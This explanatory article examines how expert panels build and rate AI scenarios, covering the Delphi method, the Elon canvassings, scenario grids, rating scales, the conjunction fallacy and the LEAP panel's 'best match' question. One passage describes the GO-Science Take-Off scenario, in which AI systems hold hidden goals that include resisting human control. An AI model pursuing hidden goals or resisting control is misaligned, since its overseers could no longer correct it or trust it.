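# Expert panels that rate AI scenarios, and the limits of nonrandom samples

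## What is a scenario panel?

A scenario panel is a group of chosen experts who rate descriptions of possible futures, called scenarios, on a common scale. A scenario can be a single sentence, such as "By 2040, AI does most routine office work", or a story of a page or more that combines several conditions. Universities, think tanks and research centres run such panels on artificial intelligence because the events in question can't be measured yet and few past cases resemble them. The result is usually a table of percentages, such as the share of the panel that finds a scenario likely, together with some of the experts' written reasons.

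Most panels follow a similar process. The organisers decide who counts as an expert and collect names from publications, job titles, earlier studies and recommendations. They write the statements and perhaps test them on a few people. They send the questionnaire, wait some weeks and use whatever answers they receive. Some organisers then report the first answers to the panel and ask again. Finally, the organisers add up the ratings and decide which results to call agreement and which to call a split, where sizeable parts of the panel gave opposing answers.

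Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions to take part in a study of European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change*. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Eight of the first 18 items asked them to rate a development, such as the creation of citizen panels on AI governance in the EU, from 1 to 5 for probability and again for desirability. The researchers then combined neighbouring ratings (a 1 with a 2, for example) and called agreement above 80% high consensus, above 70% medium and above 60% low. With 22 respondents, one answer can change the category, since 18 people on the same side make a high consensus and 17 make a medium one. The paired ratings also showed that the experts thought several of the policies they most wanted, including greater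 citizen participation, were less likely to come about.

Other studies use different scales. In one reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, experts and ordinary users rated 71 AI scenarios for likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and the overall feeling they aroused. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the ordinary users did.

### Polls, contests and unrated scenarios

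A panel's percentages mean something different from an opinion poll's because panels almost never start from a sampling frame, a list of all members of a population from which pollsters can draw at random. A country's register of residential addresses is an example. Random selection lets pollsters state a margin of error, the range within which the sample's result would usually differ from the whole population's through chance alone. Nobody keeps a register of people who understand the future of AI. Organisers could draw at random from a list of authors at a particular conference, but that is a narrower population than the "experts" of most headlines. A panel is therefore nearly always a nonrandom sample, a group of people who were invited by the organisers, recommended by others, or volunteered. For instance, an institute might invite forty researchers it knows from its own workshops.

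A forecasting contest gets its authority from the measured accuracy of its participants, so it hardly matters whom they represent. The organisers ask questions that will have a definite answer by a definite date, the participants give probabilities, and the organisers score these once the answers are known. A person who proves more accurate than almost everyone else over several years of questions about elections, prices and wars is called a superforecaster. The scores also reveal calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events and about 20 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. A panel's ratings of scenarios for 2040 cannot be scored this way before 2040, and some of the statements it rates may be too vague to score even then.

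In some scenario exercises, nobody rates anything. Planners write out several futures and work through what they would do in each. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments treat AI forecasts in a similar way, partly because the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate against. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. A scenario panel adds numerical ratings to the kind of stories these planners write, and the ratings need their own justification.

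### From Delphi to the Pew and Elon canvassings

The practice of questioning experts in rounds of questionnaires began at RAND with Project Delphi, a study for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), the experts had to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose targets in American industry and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The alternative was to collect data, which would have been slow and costly, and then run computer models almost too large for the machines of the time. Much of the input would still have been guesswork about Soviet intentions. Seven experts took part, four of them economists, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further rounds the range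 narrowed to between 167 and 360.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the experiment in the open literature in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could supply. In the Delphi procedure, experts answer individually, and the group never learns who gave which answer. Between rounds, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, usually statistical, and the experts may revise theirs. The final group opinion is also a statistic, such as the median. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that opinions in most cases converged from round to round.

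An expert who sees the group's figures may move because of a good argument, or because it is uncomfortable to be the only person who wrote 5,000. Before Delphi, RAND had tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check within a day. The bomb estimates were never checked against an outcome, so their narrowing from a hundredfold range to roughly a twofold one shows that the panel came closer to agreement, but not whether it came closer to the truth.

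A second RAND study, in 1964, applied the method to long-range forecasting. Its panels suggested future developments in fields such as automation, space and weapons, then estimated the year by which each had a 50% chance of happening. Surveys of AI researchers still use this form of question. Studies soon began to use scenarios too. Linstone and Turoff mention a 1970 study on the future of medical care whose organisers combined the events their panel had evaluated into mock newspaper articles and asked for a reaction to each article as a whole.

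By then Murray Turoff had given the method a different purpose. His Policy Delphi, introduced in 1969, is meant to draw out the ["strongest possible opposing views"] on a policy question, because he thought such questions have no experts, only informed advocates and referees. Participants rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and confidence. The scales have no neutral midpoint, though a respondent can decline to judge. Agreement is not the aim, and a sponsor may even ask for a design that hinders it. Turoff wanted to know why participants disagreed, and above all whether they lacked information or had different interests. Linstone and Turoff also warn that if organisers leave disagreements unexplored, discouraged dissenters will drop out, leaving an artificial consensus.

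They were more relaxed about the choice of participants. They argued that every committee and study panel has trouble picking a good group, so the problem is not specific to Delphi. That seems right for a method that produces a list of options and arguments, since one able advocate is enough to put an argument on the list. The defence is weaker for a method that produces a percentage, because every additional advocate on one side moves the result.

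In 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, an American research group, and Elon University in North Carolina began canvassing experts about the internet, and they reported the results as percentages. For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) emailed a list of technology experts and social analysts and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues and friends, a technique called snowball sampling. The 1,286 people who replied read short predictions for the next ten years and agreed, disagreed or challenged the wording. On the prediction that there would be at least one devastating attack on the information networks or the power grid, 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged it and 16% gave no answer. The report calls this a strong consensus among experts, although the respondents included interested members of the public. According to a note on the same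 page as the headline finding, nobody can compute a margin of error for these data, and the results describe only the people who completed the survey.

Pew and Elon produced 48 reports together between 2004 and 2023. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center now handles the university's part of the work and has continued the canvassings into 2026.

### Two methods in one report

In February 2024 the Elon centre published a study of AI's effects by 2040, the first in the series to include a national poll alongside the canvassing. The two groups of respondents answered many of the same questions within a few weeks of each other, so the study is an unusually clear example of how the methods differ.

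The polling firm Ipsos surveyed the public half. According to Elon University's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024), Ipsos recruits its standing panel by randomly selecting telephone numbers and residential addresses, and gives a computer and a connection to people who have no internet access. In October 2023 it questioned 1,021 US adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 percentage points (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024). On balance, 29% of respondents expected AI to make daily life worse and 17% expected it to make life better. Because Ipsos recruits at random, the centre could offer these figures as estimates of what American adults expect, but they don't show what will happen by 2040. When asked how much they had heard or read about AI, 59% of respondents said a little and 9% said nothing.

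For the expert half of their study, Rainie and Anderson (2024) invited about 2,000 people directly. Many names came from Elon's earlier studies, including some from a 2003 project on people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. Of the 328 people who answered at least one question, 251 answered the multiple-choice questions and 166 wrote out their expectations. Invitees could forward the link, so the exact response rate is unknown, though 328 replies to 2,000 invitations would be about 16%. Among respondents who named their main field, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 14% futurists or consultants and 9% technology developers or administrators. A list with more engineers and fewer futurists might have produced different results, but we can't estimate the difference from the data.

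In *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024), Rainie and Anderson openly call their work a "nonscientific canvassing (based on a nonrandom sample)". They could claim only that these particular people held these views for these reasons. The essays are probably the more valuable part, since the strength of an argument does not depend on how many people submitted it. Elon University was less careful in its press release, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opens with the serious concerns that "technology experts and the U.S. public share", as though the study had measured two populations.

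The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* also compares the two groups' worries. Apart from the sampling, the figures are harder to compare because the public could answer "not sure", and between 17% and 30% did so on each topic, while the experts' table for the same questions has no "not sure" column. The middle column below shows the public's figures recalculated for only those who gave a definite answer.

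| Expected effect of AI by 2040 | Public, all respondents | Public, without "not sure" and refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: more negative | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| Politics and elections: more negative | 51% | 69% | 67% |
| Job opportunities: more negative | 55% | 69% | 43% |
| Wealth inequality: more negative | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| Daily work tasks: more positive | 31% | 38% | 72% |
| Healthcare: more positive | 36% | 47% | 78% |

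Experts look considerably more worried than the public about privacy and politics, but the gap nearly disappears when undecided respondents are excluded. On jobs, where the public is more worried, excluding them more than doubles the gap. Undecided respondents might not have divided like everyone else, so excluding them could also mislead. But if the treatment of one answer option can remove a 16-point difference, it would be unwise to read much into such differences between a random sample and a nonrandom one.

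Only the experts answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Of these experts, 48% said it was very or somewhat likely that AGI could pose an existential risk to humanity at some point, probably after 2040, and 46% said this was very or somewhat unlikely. The public split evenly on a different question, whether people can design AI programs that consistently make decisions in people's best interest, with 31% saying yes, 31% saying no and 38% not sure. The public's percentages estimate the views of all American adults, while the experts' percentages describe only the roughly 250 who replied, among whom the two-point lead amounts to about five people.

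A split among such experts may reflect a real division among people who know the subject, or only a division among those who had the time and motive to reply. Another large question is whether the probabilities that experts give can be trusted. A rating of "somewhat likely" is not a probability, but other panels ask for a number, and once a figure such as 5% for a catastrophe is in print, readers will tend to treat it like a forecast of rain. Weather forecasters can check themselves against thousands of past forecasts, but no such record exists for an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

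## How are AI scenarios composed, and what do experts rate?

A one-sentence prediction needs little more than careful wording, but a composed scenario combines several conditions, such as fast progress, few developers and weak regulation. Even a short list of conditions allows more combinations than a panel could read, so the organisers choose a few and the experts see only those. Researchers mostly compose scenarios using one of four methods, or a mixture of them.

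### Two axes

In the simplest method, planners choose two important and very uncertain factors, name two opposite outcomes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses such a grid. One axis runs from gradual progress to fast progress, in which AI automates much of AI research. The other runs from centralised development, with a single dominant actor, to decentralised development, with several competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has also sorted AI futures on two axes.

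Such a grid is easy to remember, which helps when a minister has only ten minutes. But it leaves out any question whose answer doesn't follow from the two axes. CFG's grid, for example, doesn't show whether AI systems do what their developers intend, although this could determine whether the outcome is very good or terrible when progress is fast. CFG also has five main scenarios, so at least two must share one of the grid's four boxes. It composed the scenarios from nine conditions and used the two axes only to help readers navigate them.

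### Morphological analysis

Planners can use morphological analysis to include more factors. They list the dimensions of a problem and the states each dimension can take, then form every combination of one state from each dimension. Next they check the states in pairs and remove every combination containing two states that could not occur together. Finally, they group the remaining combinations and write a story for each group.

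CFG began in 2024 with 25 factors and cut them to nine, mainly by dropping factors that were causes or consequences of others. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. Each of the nine was a yes/no condition, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Nine conditions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers to two conditions removes 2⁷ = 128 of these, a quarter of the total.

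One pair that CFG struck out combined an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments with no automated AI research. Its researchers thought that governments would not make AI such a high security priority without the gains from automated research. That political judgement is debatable, because CFG's definition of the race only requires both governments to launch big projects, worth more than $10 billion for instance, and they might do that just because they expect a breakthrough.

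CFG's researchers then grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, wrote them up year by year and showed the drafts to 20 experts. The experts' comments changed some of the plots. For example, the arms race originally ended in open conflict, and CFG added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

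The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) instead let experts vote on which scenarios to use. For its 2023 scenarios, it crossed the extremes of five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation), which made 32 combinations. It then tested the outcomes against each other, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative as a set, so the selection doesn't show which futures they expected.

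*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) built scenarios from 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions had four possible states and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to rate individually, so the experts rated each state by itself, 79 for likelihood and 42 for impact, and the researchers composed the scenarios afterwards. As Kilian explained when recruiting respondents in *AI Alternative Futures*, the method averages the ratings of each state, combines the averages in pairs, and uses a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar values. This produced four scenarios. In the mildest, Balancing Act, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In the most disruptive,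 Emergence, a single powerful system takes off quickly.

The procedure makes an enormous number of combinations manageable, but the respondents never rated any of the four futures as a whole. The researchers also combined the ratings in a questionable way, by averaging them. Artificial general intelligence had an average likelihood of 0.51 and a moderately fast, competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. This makes the two together more likely than the first alone, which is impossible. Averaging also ignores whether one state makes the other easier or harder to reach. Kilian presented the work as an exploration rather than a forecast, and admitted below the recruitment post that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

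### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

A third method starts from the pace of AI progress and describes a world for each pace. The forecasting panel LEAP gives its experts slow, moderate and rapid versions, and GO-Science organised its newer set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in much the same way. By the end of the decade, progress has slowed in two of the GO-Science scenarios, continued in two and taken off in one. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, which now treat job loss and AI adoption separately.

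Two scenarios with the same pace can differ in other ways. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers who use AI. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, the United States and China race each other, developers neglect safety, and AI systems have hidden goals that include resisting human control. The set has no scenario for someone who expects very rapid progress and well-controlled AI. If a panel had to rate Take-Off for likelihood, that person might give it a low score because of the hidden goals or a high one because of the pace, and readers couldn't tell from the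 total which feature had driven the score. GO-Science notes that its scenarios generally link higher capability to higher adoption, and that law, culture or restricted access could break this link.

### One risk under two policies

Scenarios can also keep the risk the same and change the policy. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) did this for the effects of generative AI on news and information. For each of 50 types of impact, GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote three pairs of scenarios, with one scenario in each pair set before a regulation and the other after it. The researchers checked the 150 pairs and discarded 33. People then rated the remaining scenarios for severity, plausibility, magnitude and how specifically the harm fell on vulnerable groups.

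The interesting result is the difference between the ratings of the two versions. A rater who is pessimistic about AI in general will probably give both a high severity, so much of that pessimism cancels out. The remaining difference is the perceived effect of the regulation, which may be larger or smaller than its real effect. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study with the University of Queensland, also varies the policy assumption, with a "business as usual" case in which organisations add no further safeguards specific to AI.

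### What the choice of scenarios leaves out

GO-Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its 2023 set of scenarios. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which contains the set, explains that policymakers need to test new policies against the scenarios, so the scenarios could not already include such policies. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought that government would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits. Even the scenario with the least technical progress is titled AI Disappoints, though GO-Science stressed that a better future was plausible.

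The 2026 set also assumes no new policy from the UK government, but GO-Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, allied countries agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. Scenarios can evidently assume no new British policy and still include good outcomes. The gap in the 2023 set came from a choice about what would challenge policymakers most.

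The organisers' decision to remove every largely happy scenario may also have affected the public's reactions. GO-Science commissioned a small public engagement exercise based on the five scenarios from 2023, and participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, though perhaps most people do.

CFG made a similar choice about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. Another exclusion may have been accidental. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG ruled out futures that combine a clear front-runner, defined as any developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, with an American lead over China of less than a year. If these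 definitions are taken literally, a Chinese company with a one-year lead meets both conditions, so the rule also excludes that future, which hardly anyone would call impossible.

Using a language model to write the scenarios doesn't ensure that they cover a wide range of impacts. *Simulating Policy Impacts* first gave GPT-4 only ten broad themes, but the model kept returning to a few types of impact and rarely covered others, so the study specified all 50 types.

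Planners can tolerate gaps like these in a list of scenarios, because a policy that fails in one bad future has a weakness whether or not the list includes a good one. The gaps matter more when a panel rates the scenarios. If all five options describe troubled futures, most of the experts are certain to choose one. A panel could at least offer "none of these" and ask the experts who choose it to describe what they expect.

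### Six scales

Once the organisers have scenarios, they have to decide what to ask about them. For the statement "By 2030, a binding treaty limits the most powerful AI systems," an expert could give all the answers in this table without contradiction.

| Scale | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this happen, given what we know? | Yes |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? | 5% |
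| Desirability | Would you want it to happen? | Very much |
| Feasibility | Could governments do it if they tried? | Yes, with great effort |
| Impact | If it happened, how much would change? | A great deal |
| Points spread over outcomes | Divide 100 points among no treaty, a voluntary one and a binding one. | 75, 20 and 5 |

If a report says only that the expert "rated the treaty highly", readers will have to guess which question the expert was answering.

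Plausibility and likelihood are especially easy to confuse. An early version of Kilian's questionnaire, *Scenario Mapping*, asked respondents to rank conditions by plausibility. A later version asked for "likelihood (plausibility)", as if they were synonyms, and the published article reports likelihood. The later version also converted its ratings into percentages in two different ways. "Very likely" meant 80–95% in one place and 91–100% in another, so an expert who thought something had an 85% chance could correctly tick either "likely" or "very likely".

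The respondents also rated each state separately, so their answers didn't have to add up to 100%. The average likelihood was 42% for advanced AI within 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years, and 43% for more than 40 years. These figures add up to 151%, although only one of the three can be true. Asking each expert to divide 100 points among them would have prevented this. MIT used this type of scale for harm, asking experts to spread probability over five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

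Respondents rated the impact of each condition on the assumption that it had already occurred, so a fast takeoff could have the highest impact, 88 out of 100, with a likelihood of only 45. The impact scale ran from conditions that would greatly increase stability and security to those that would greatly decrease them. A low score therefore meant a good effect rather than a small one. International cooperation on AI scored 13, among the lowest in the survey, because respondents expected it to improve stability and security.

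### Desirable and probable in the European Policy Delphi

The European study by Ojanen and colleagues asked for two of these ratings side by side. The researchers tried out their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, ran the two rounds between April and June 2024, and published the results in December 2025. One or two of the 22 first-round experts skipped some of the ratings. These were the averages for the eight statements on the five-point scales, where 3 was neutral:

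| Statement (shortened) | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The new European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
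| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Governments severely restrict ever larger AI models over safety concerns | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies away | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Of the experts who rated the sentence on global governance, 86% called the outcome desirable or very desirable, and 28% called it likely or very likely. Depending on which figure it cited, a press release could announce that experts overwhelmingly support the outcome or that they expect failure.

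Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability, and conclude that the experts saw the policies they most wanted as among the least realistic. The table supports a weaker claim. All six statements that the panel wanted scored lower for probability than for desirability. But the average probability scores for global governance and citizen panels, 2.91 and 2.82, are just below neutral, so the panel was only mildly doubtful. The experts rated the statement that EU rules would drive companies away as the least probable of all, and they did not want it to come true. Points of probability and points of desirability are different units, so a gap of 1.5 between the two scores doesn't measure anything.

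The ratings suggest that these experts could separate their hopes from their expectations. Their probability ratings did not rise and fall with their desirability ratings, and they gave the highest probability to the statement they most disliked.

When the experts ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance, citizen participation came last, although its desirability rating had been the second highest of the eight. The average positions were close, ranging from 2.81 to 3.14, but the result still shows that people can want something and consider other things more important. In the second round, 84% rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important for keeping the EU's rules up to date, the highest share for any of the six options. This rating does not measure how likely the authorities are to receive the money.

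The second round asked new questions, so it could not show whether the experts would have changed their minds about the eight statements. The researchers shared only general findings from the first round and let new people join, so 12 of the 19 second-round respondents had taken part in the first. This design suits a Policy Delphi, which does not aim at agreement.

The experts did not rate feasibility separately, although Turoff's original Policy Delphi included it alongside desirability. The study nonetheless describes greater citizen participation as less probable and less feasible. Some experts discussed practical obstacles in their comments, but the scores alone don't show whether the panel thought the EU would be unable to set up citizen panels on AI or would not bother to.

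## Is a scenario's rating a probability?

Suppose a scenario has five conditions and an expert gives each a 70% chance. If the conditions are independent, meaning that knowing whether some hold doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The expert could therefore correctly rate each condition as likely and the whole scenario as unlikely.

The conditions in AI scenarios are rarely independent. Fast progress, for example, probably makes a race between governments more likely, and a race makes strict regulation less likely. A scenario's probability is the chance of the first condition, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. If the first of five conditions has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the result is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, about 46%.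 But if the panel only rates each condition separately at 70%, the scenario's probability could be anywhere from zero, if at least one condition always fails, to 70%, if all five always occur together. The organisers also need to ask how the conditions affect each other, or ask about the scenario as a whole.

A very detailed scenario will nearly always have a low probability. CFG's nine yes/no conditions allow 512 combinations, so the average combination has a 0.2% chance. But a broad outcome can be likely even when each scenario that leads to it is unlikely. If people lose control of AI systems in ten mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 2% chance, the chance of losing control in one of these ways is 20%. Someone who dismisses a catastrophe because one scenario needs many steps also has to show that there are few other routes to it.

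### The conjunction fallacy

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people handle this arithmetic in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People commit what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

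In July 1982 they also tested 115 professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland that year. The geometric means of the estimates, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Similarly, the forecasters put the chance of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of that drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

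Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But this design has an advantage over the Linda problem. A student who sees both Linda options might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and then the popular answer is reasonable. A forecaster who read only about the suspension of relations had no reason to assume it meant a suspension without an invasion of Poland.

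The extra detail probably worked by supplying a cause. An invasion of Poland explains why two superpowers would suddenly break off relations, which is otherwise hard to imagine. Added details can make a story more coherent, and people tend to judge probability by coherence. But the experiment doesn't show which group's estimate was worse. The first group may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an invasion, or the second too high because they had read about one. A scenario can therefore help a panel notice a route it would have overlooked, but it can also make that route look more probable than it is.

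Tversky and Kahneman found that some wordings reduce the error. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men who had suffered one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. That wording suits AI scenarios less well, because 2030 will happen only once. A simpler precaution is to ask half of the panel about the full story and the other half about the outcome alone. If the full story gets the higher number, the organisers can't use the ratings as probabilities.

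### Fitting best and coming true

Many panels present three or four scenarios and ask which one will fit best, instead of asking whether a given scenario will come true. A scenario can be the best of three descriptions of 2030 even if half of its details are wrong, just as a traveller in Madrid is nearer to Paris than to London or Rome but is not in Paris.

One of the scenarios has to fit best, ties aside, so the probabilities of fitting best must add up to 100%. But the probabilities that each scenario comes true in every detail might add up to 2%, with the other 98% going to futures that nobody wrote down. A scenario at the end of the range is also the best fit for every future beyond it. For example, a slowest scenario that includes moderate improvements would still fit best if AI stopped improving.

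The probability that a scenario will fit best can be useful if readers remember that this is what it measures. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for forecasts of American economic growth in each case. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The median growth forecasts to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% a year. Weighting these by the probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as the median economist's forecast without any scenario. The calculation mixes averages with medians, so it is only a rough check, but the weighting makes sense because the three cases together cover every possible future.

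If an expert reads the scenarios literally, they don't cover every possible outcome. Karger and colleagues treated an overall forecast as incoherent if it fell outside the range of the expert's three conditional forecasts, and left it out of the main analysis unless the expert revised it. This is a good rule if each scenario includes every outcome it fits best. But an expert who expected AI to stagnate and read the "slow progress" description literally could reasonably forecast lower growth overall than in any of the three scenarios.

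### The LEAP question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how easily these questions get mixed up. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, runs the panel and sends monthly questionnaires to selected AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published the first results in November 2025. One question used three scenarios for the end of 2030, each several paragraphs long. These are some of the abilities they describe:

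| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an expert 8 hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
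| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | Still can't drive everywhere a person can | Can drive everywhere a person can | Can also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

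The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts if an AI system is roughly as reliable at it as a human professional and costs no more than the professional would have earned for the same work in 2025. Experts were told that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and were asked for the best overall match. An expert who expected AI to excel at mathematics but robots to remain clumsy therefore had to decide how much weight to give each.

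The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The institute plans to resolve the question by asking the panel to choose in December 2030. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Murphy and colleagues first reported these answers as chances. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". In a footnote, they instead described the answers as participants' estimates of the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. Their description of the 28% also left out that the scenario only had to be the closest match, and it changed the scenario itself, which includes progress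 beyond 2025 levels, such as dishwashing robots in some homes.

### What Bouchard and titotal objected to

Yarrow Bouchard, an online commentator, criticised the question within days. Bouchard complained that the institute had presented the answers as plain probabilities of the scenarios, although the experts had only considered which of three would match best. Bouchard also thought that even the slow scenario described remarkable progress, and pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website known for optimism about AI, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Calling this scenario "slow" and offering nothing slower might lead respondents to treat a lot of progress as the minimum.

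Bouchard's third objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure of it and the other is 99% sure.

Another commentator, who writes as titotal, worked through the arithmetic and persuaded the institute. An example with similar numbers shows the problem. Imagine an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that the rapid scenario will fit best. If it does, the expert expects 85% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, the expert expects 20% of the panel to choose it anyway, because some people are easily impressed. Here are the expert's answers to five questions that a reader might confuse:

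| Question about the rapid scenario | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will every detail come true? | Perhaps 1% |
| Will it fit best? | 23% |
| Will it be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose it, averaged over the possible futures? | 35% |
| What is the single most likely share? | 20% |

The 35% is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%. This average is the best answer if the organisers score forecasts by squared error, because it minimises the expected squared error. LEAP's rules score numerical estimates this way. If the organisers used absolute error instead, the expert should answer 20%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire, and those who don't may write down their own probability.

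A reader also cannot recover the probability from the published share. If all the experts had made the assumptions in this example, an average answer of 23% would mean that they gave the rapid scenario about a 5% chance of fitting best. If they had expected 5% of the panel to choose it wrongly, instead of 20%, the same answer would mean they gave it about a 22% chance. The share equals the probability when the whole panel is certain to recognise the right scenario, or when the expected mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

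Bouchard's own example, which slightly supports the institute, is the question of what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all of them or almost none will, so Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is about 51%, which is that person's probability. The vote-share question works for eruptions because everyone will agree afterwards on whether one happened, but it works much less well for the three LEAP scenarios, since people may well disagree about them even in 2030.

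### The authors' reply and the correction

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, accepted early on that the results needed the words "best matching". But Murphy defended the choice of scenarios, arguing that a longer list would have tired the respondents and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had said that the slow scenario had already come true, although Bouchard thought it far too ambitious.

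Part of the slow scenario now looks modest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the testing organisation METR found in May 2026 that a preview of an Anthropic model could do, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Such a model can probably do a good share of eight-hour jobs too. But this doesn't answer the complaint that there was no option below "slow". The 28% still combines people who expect the slow scenario with people who expect much less, and nobody can separate them.

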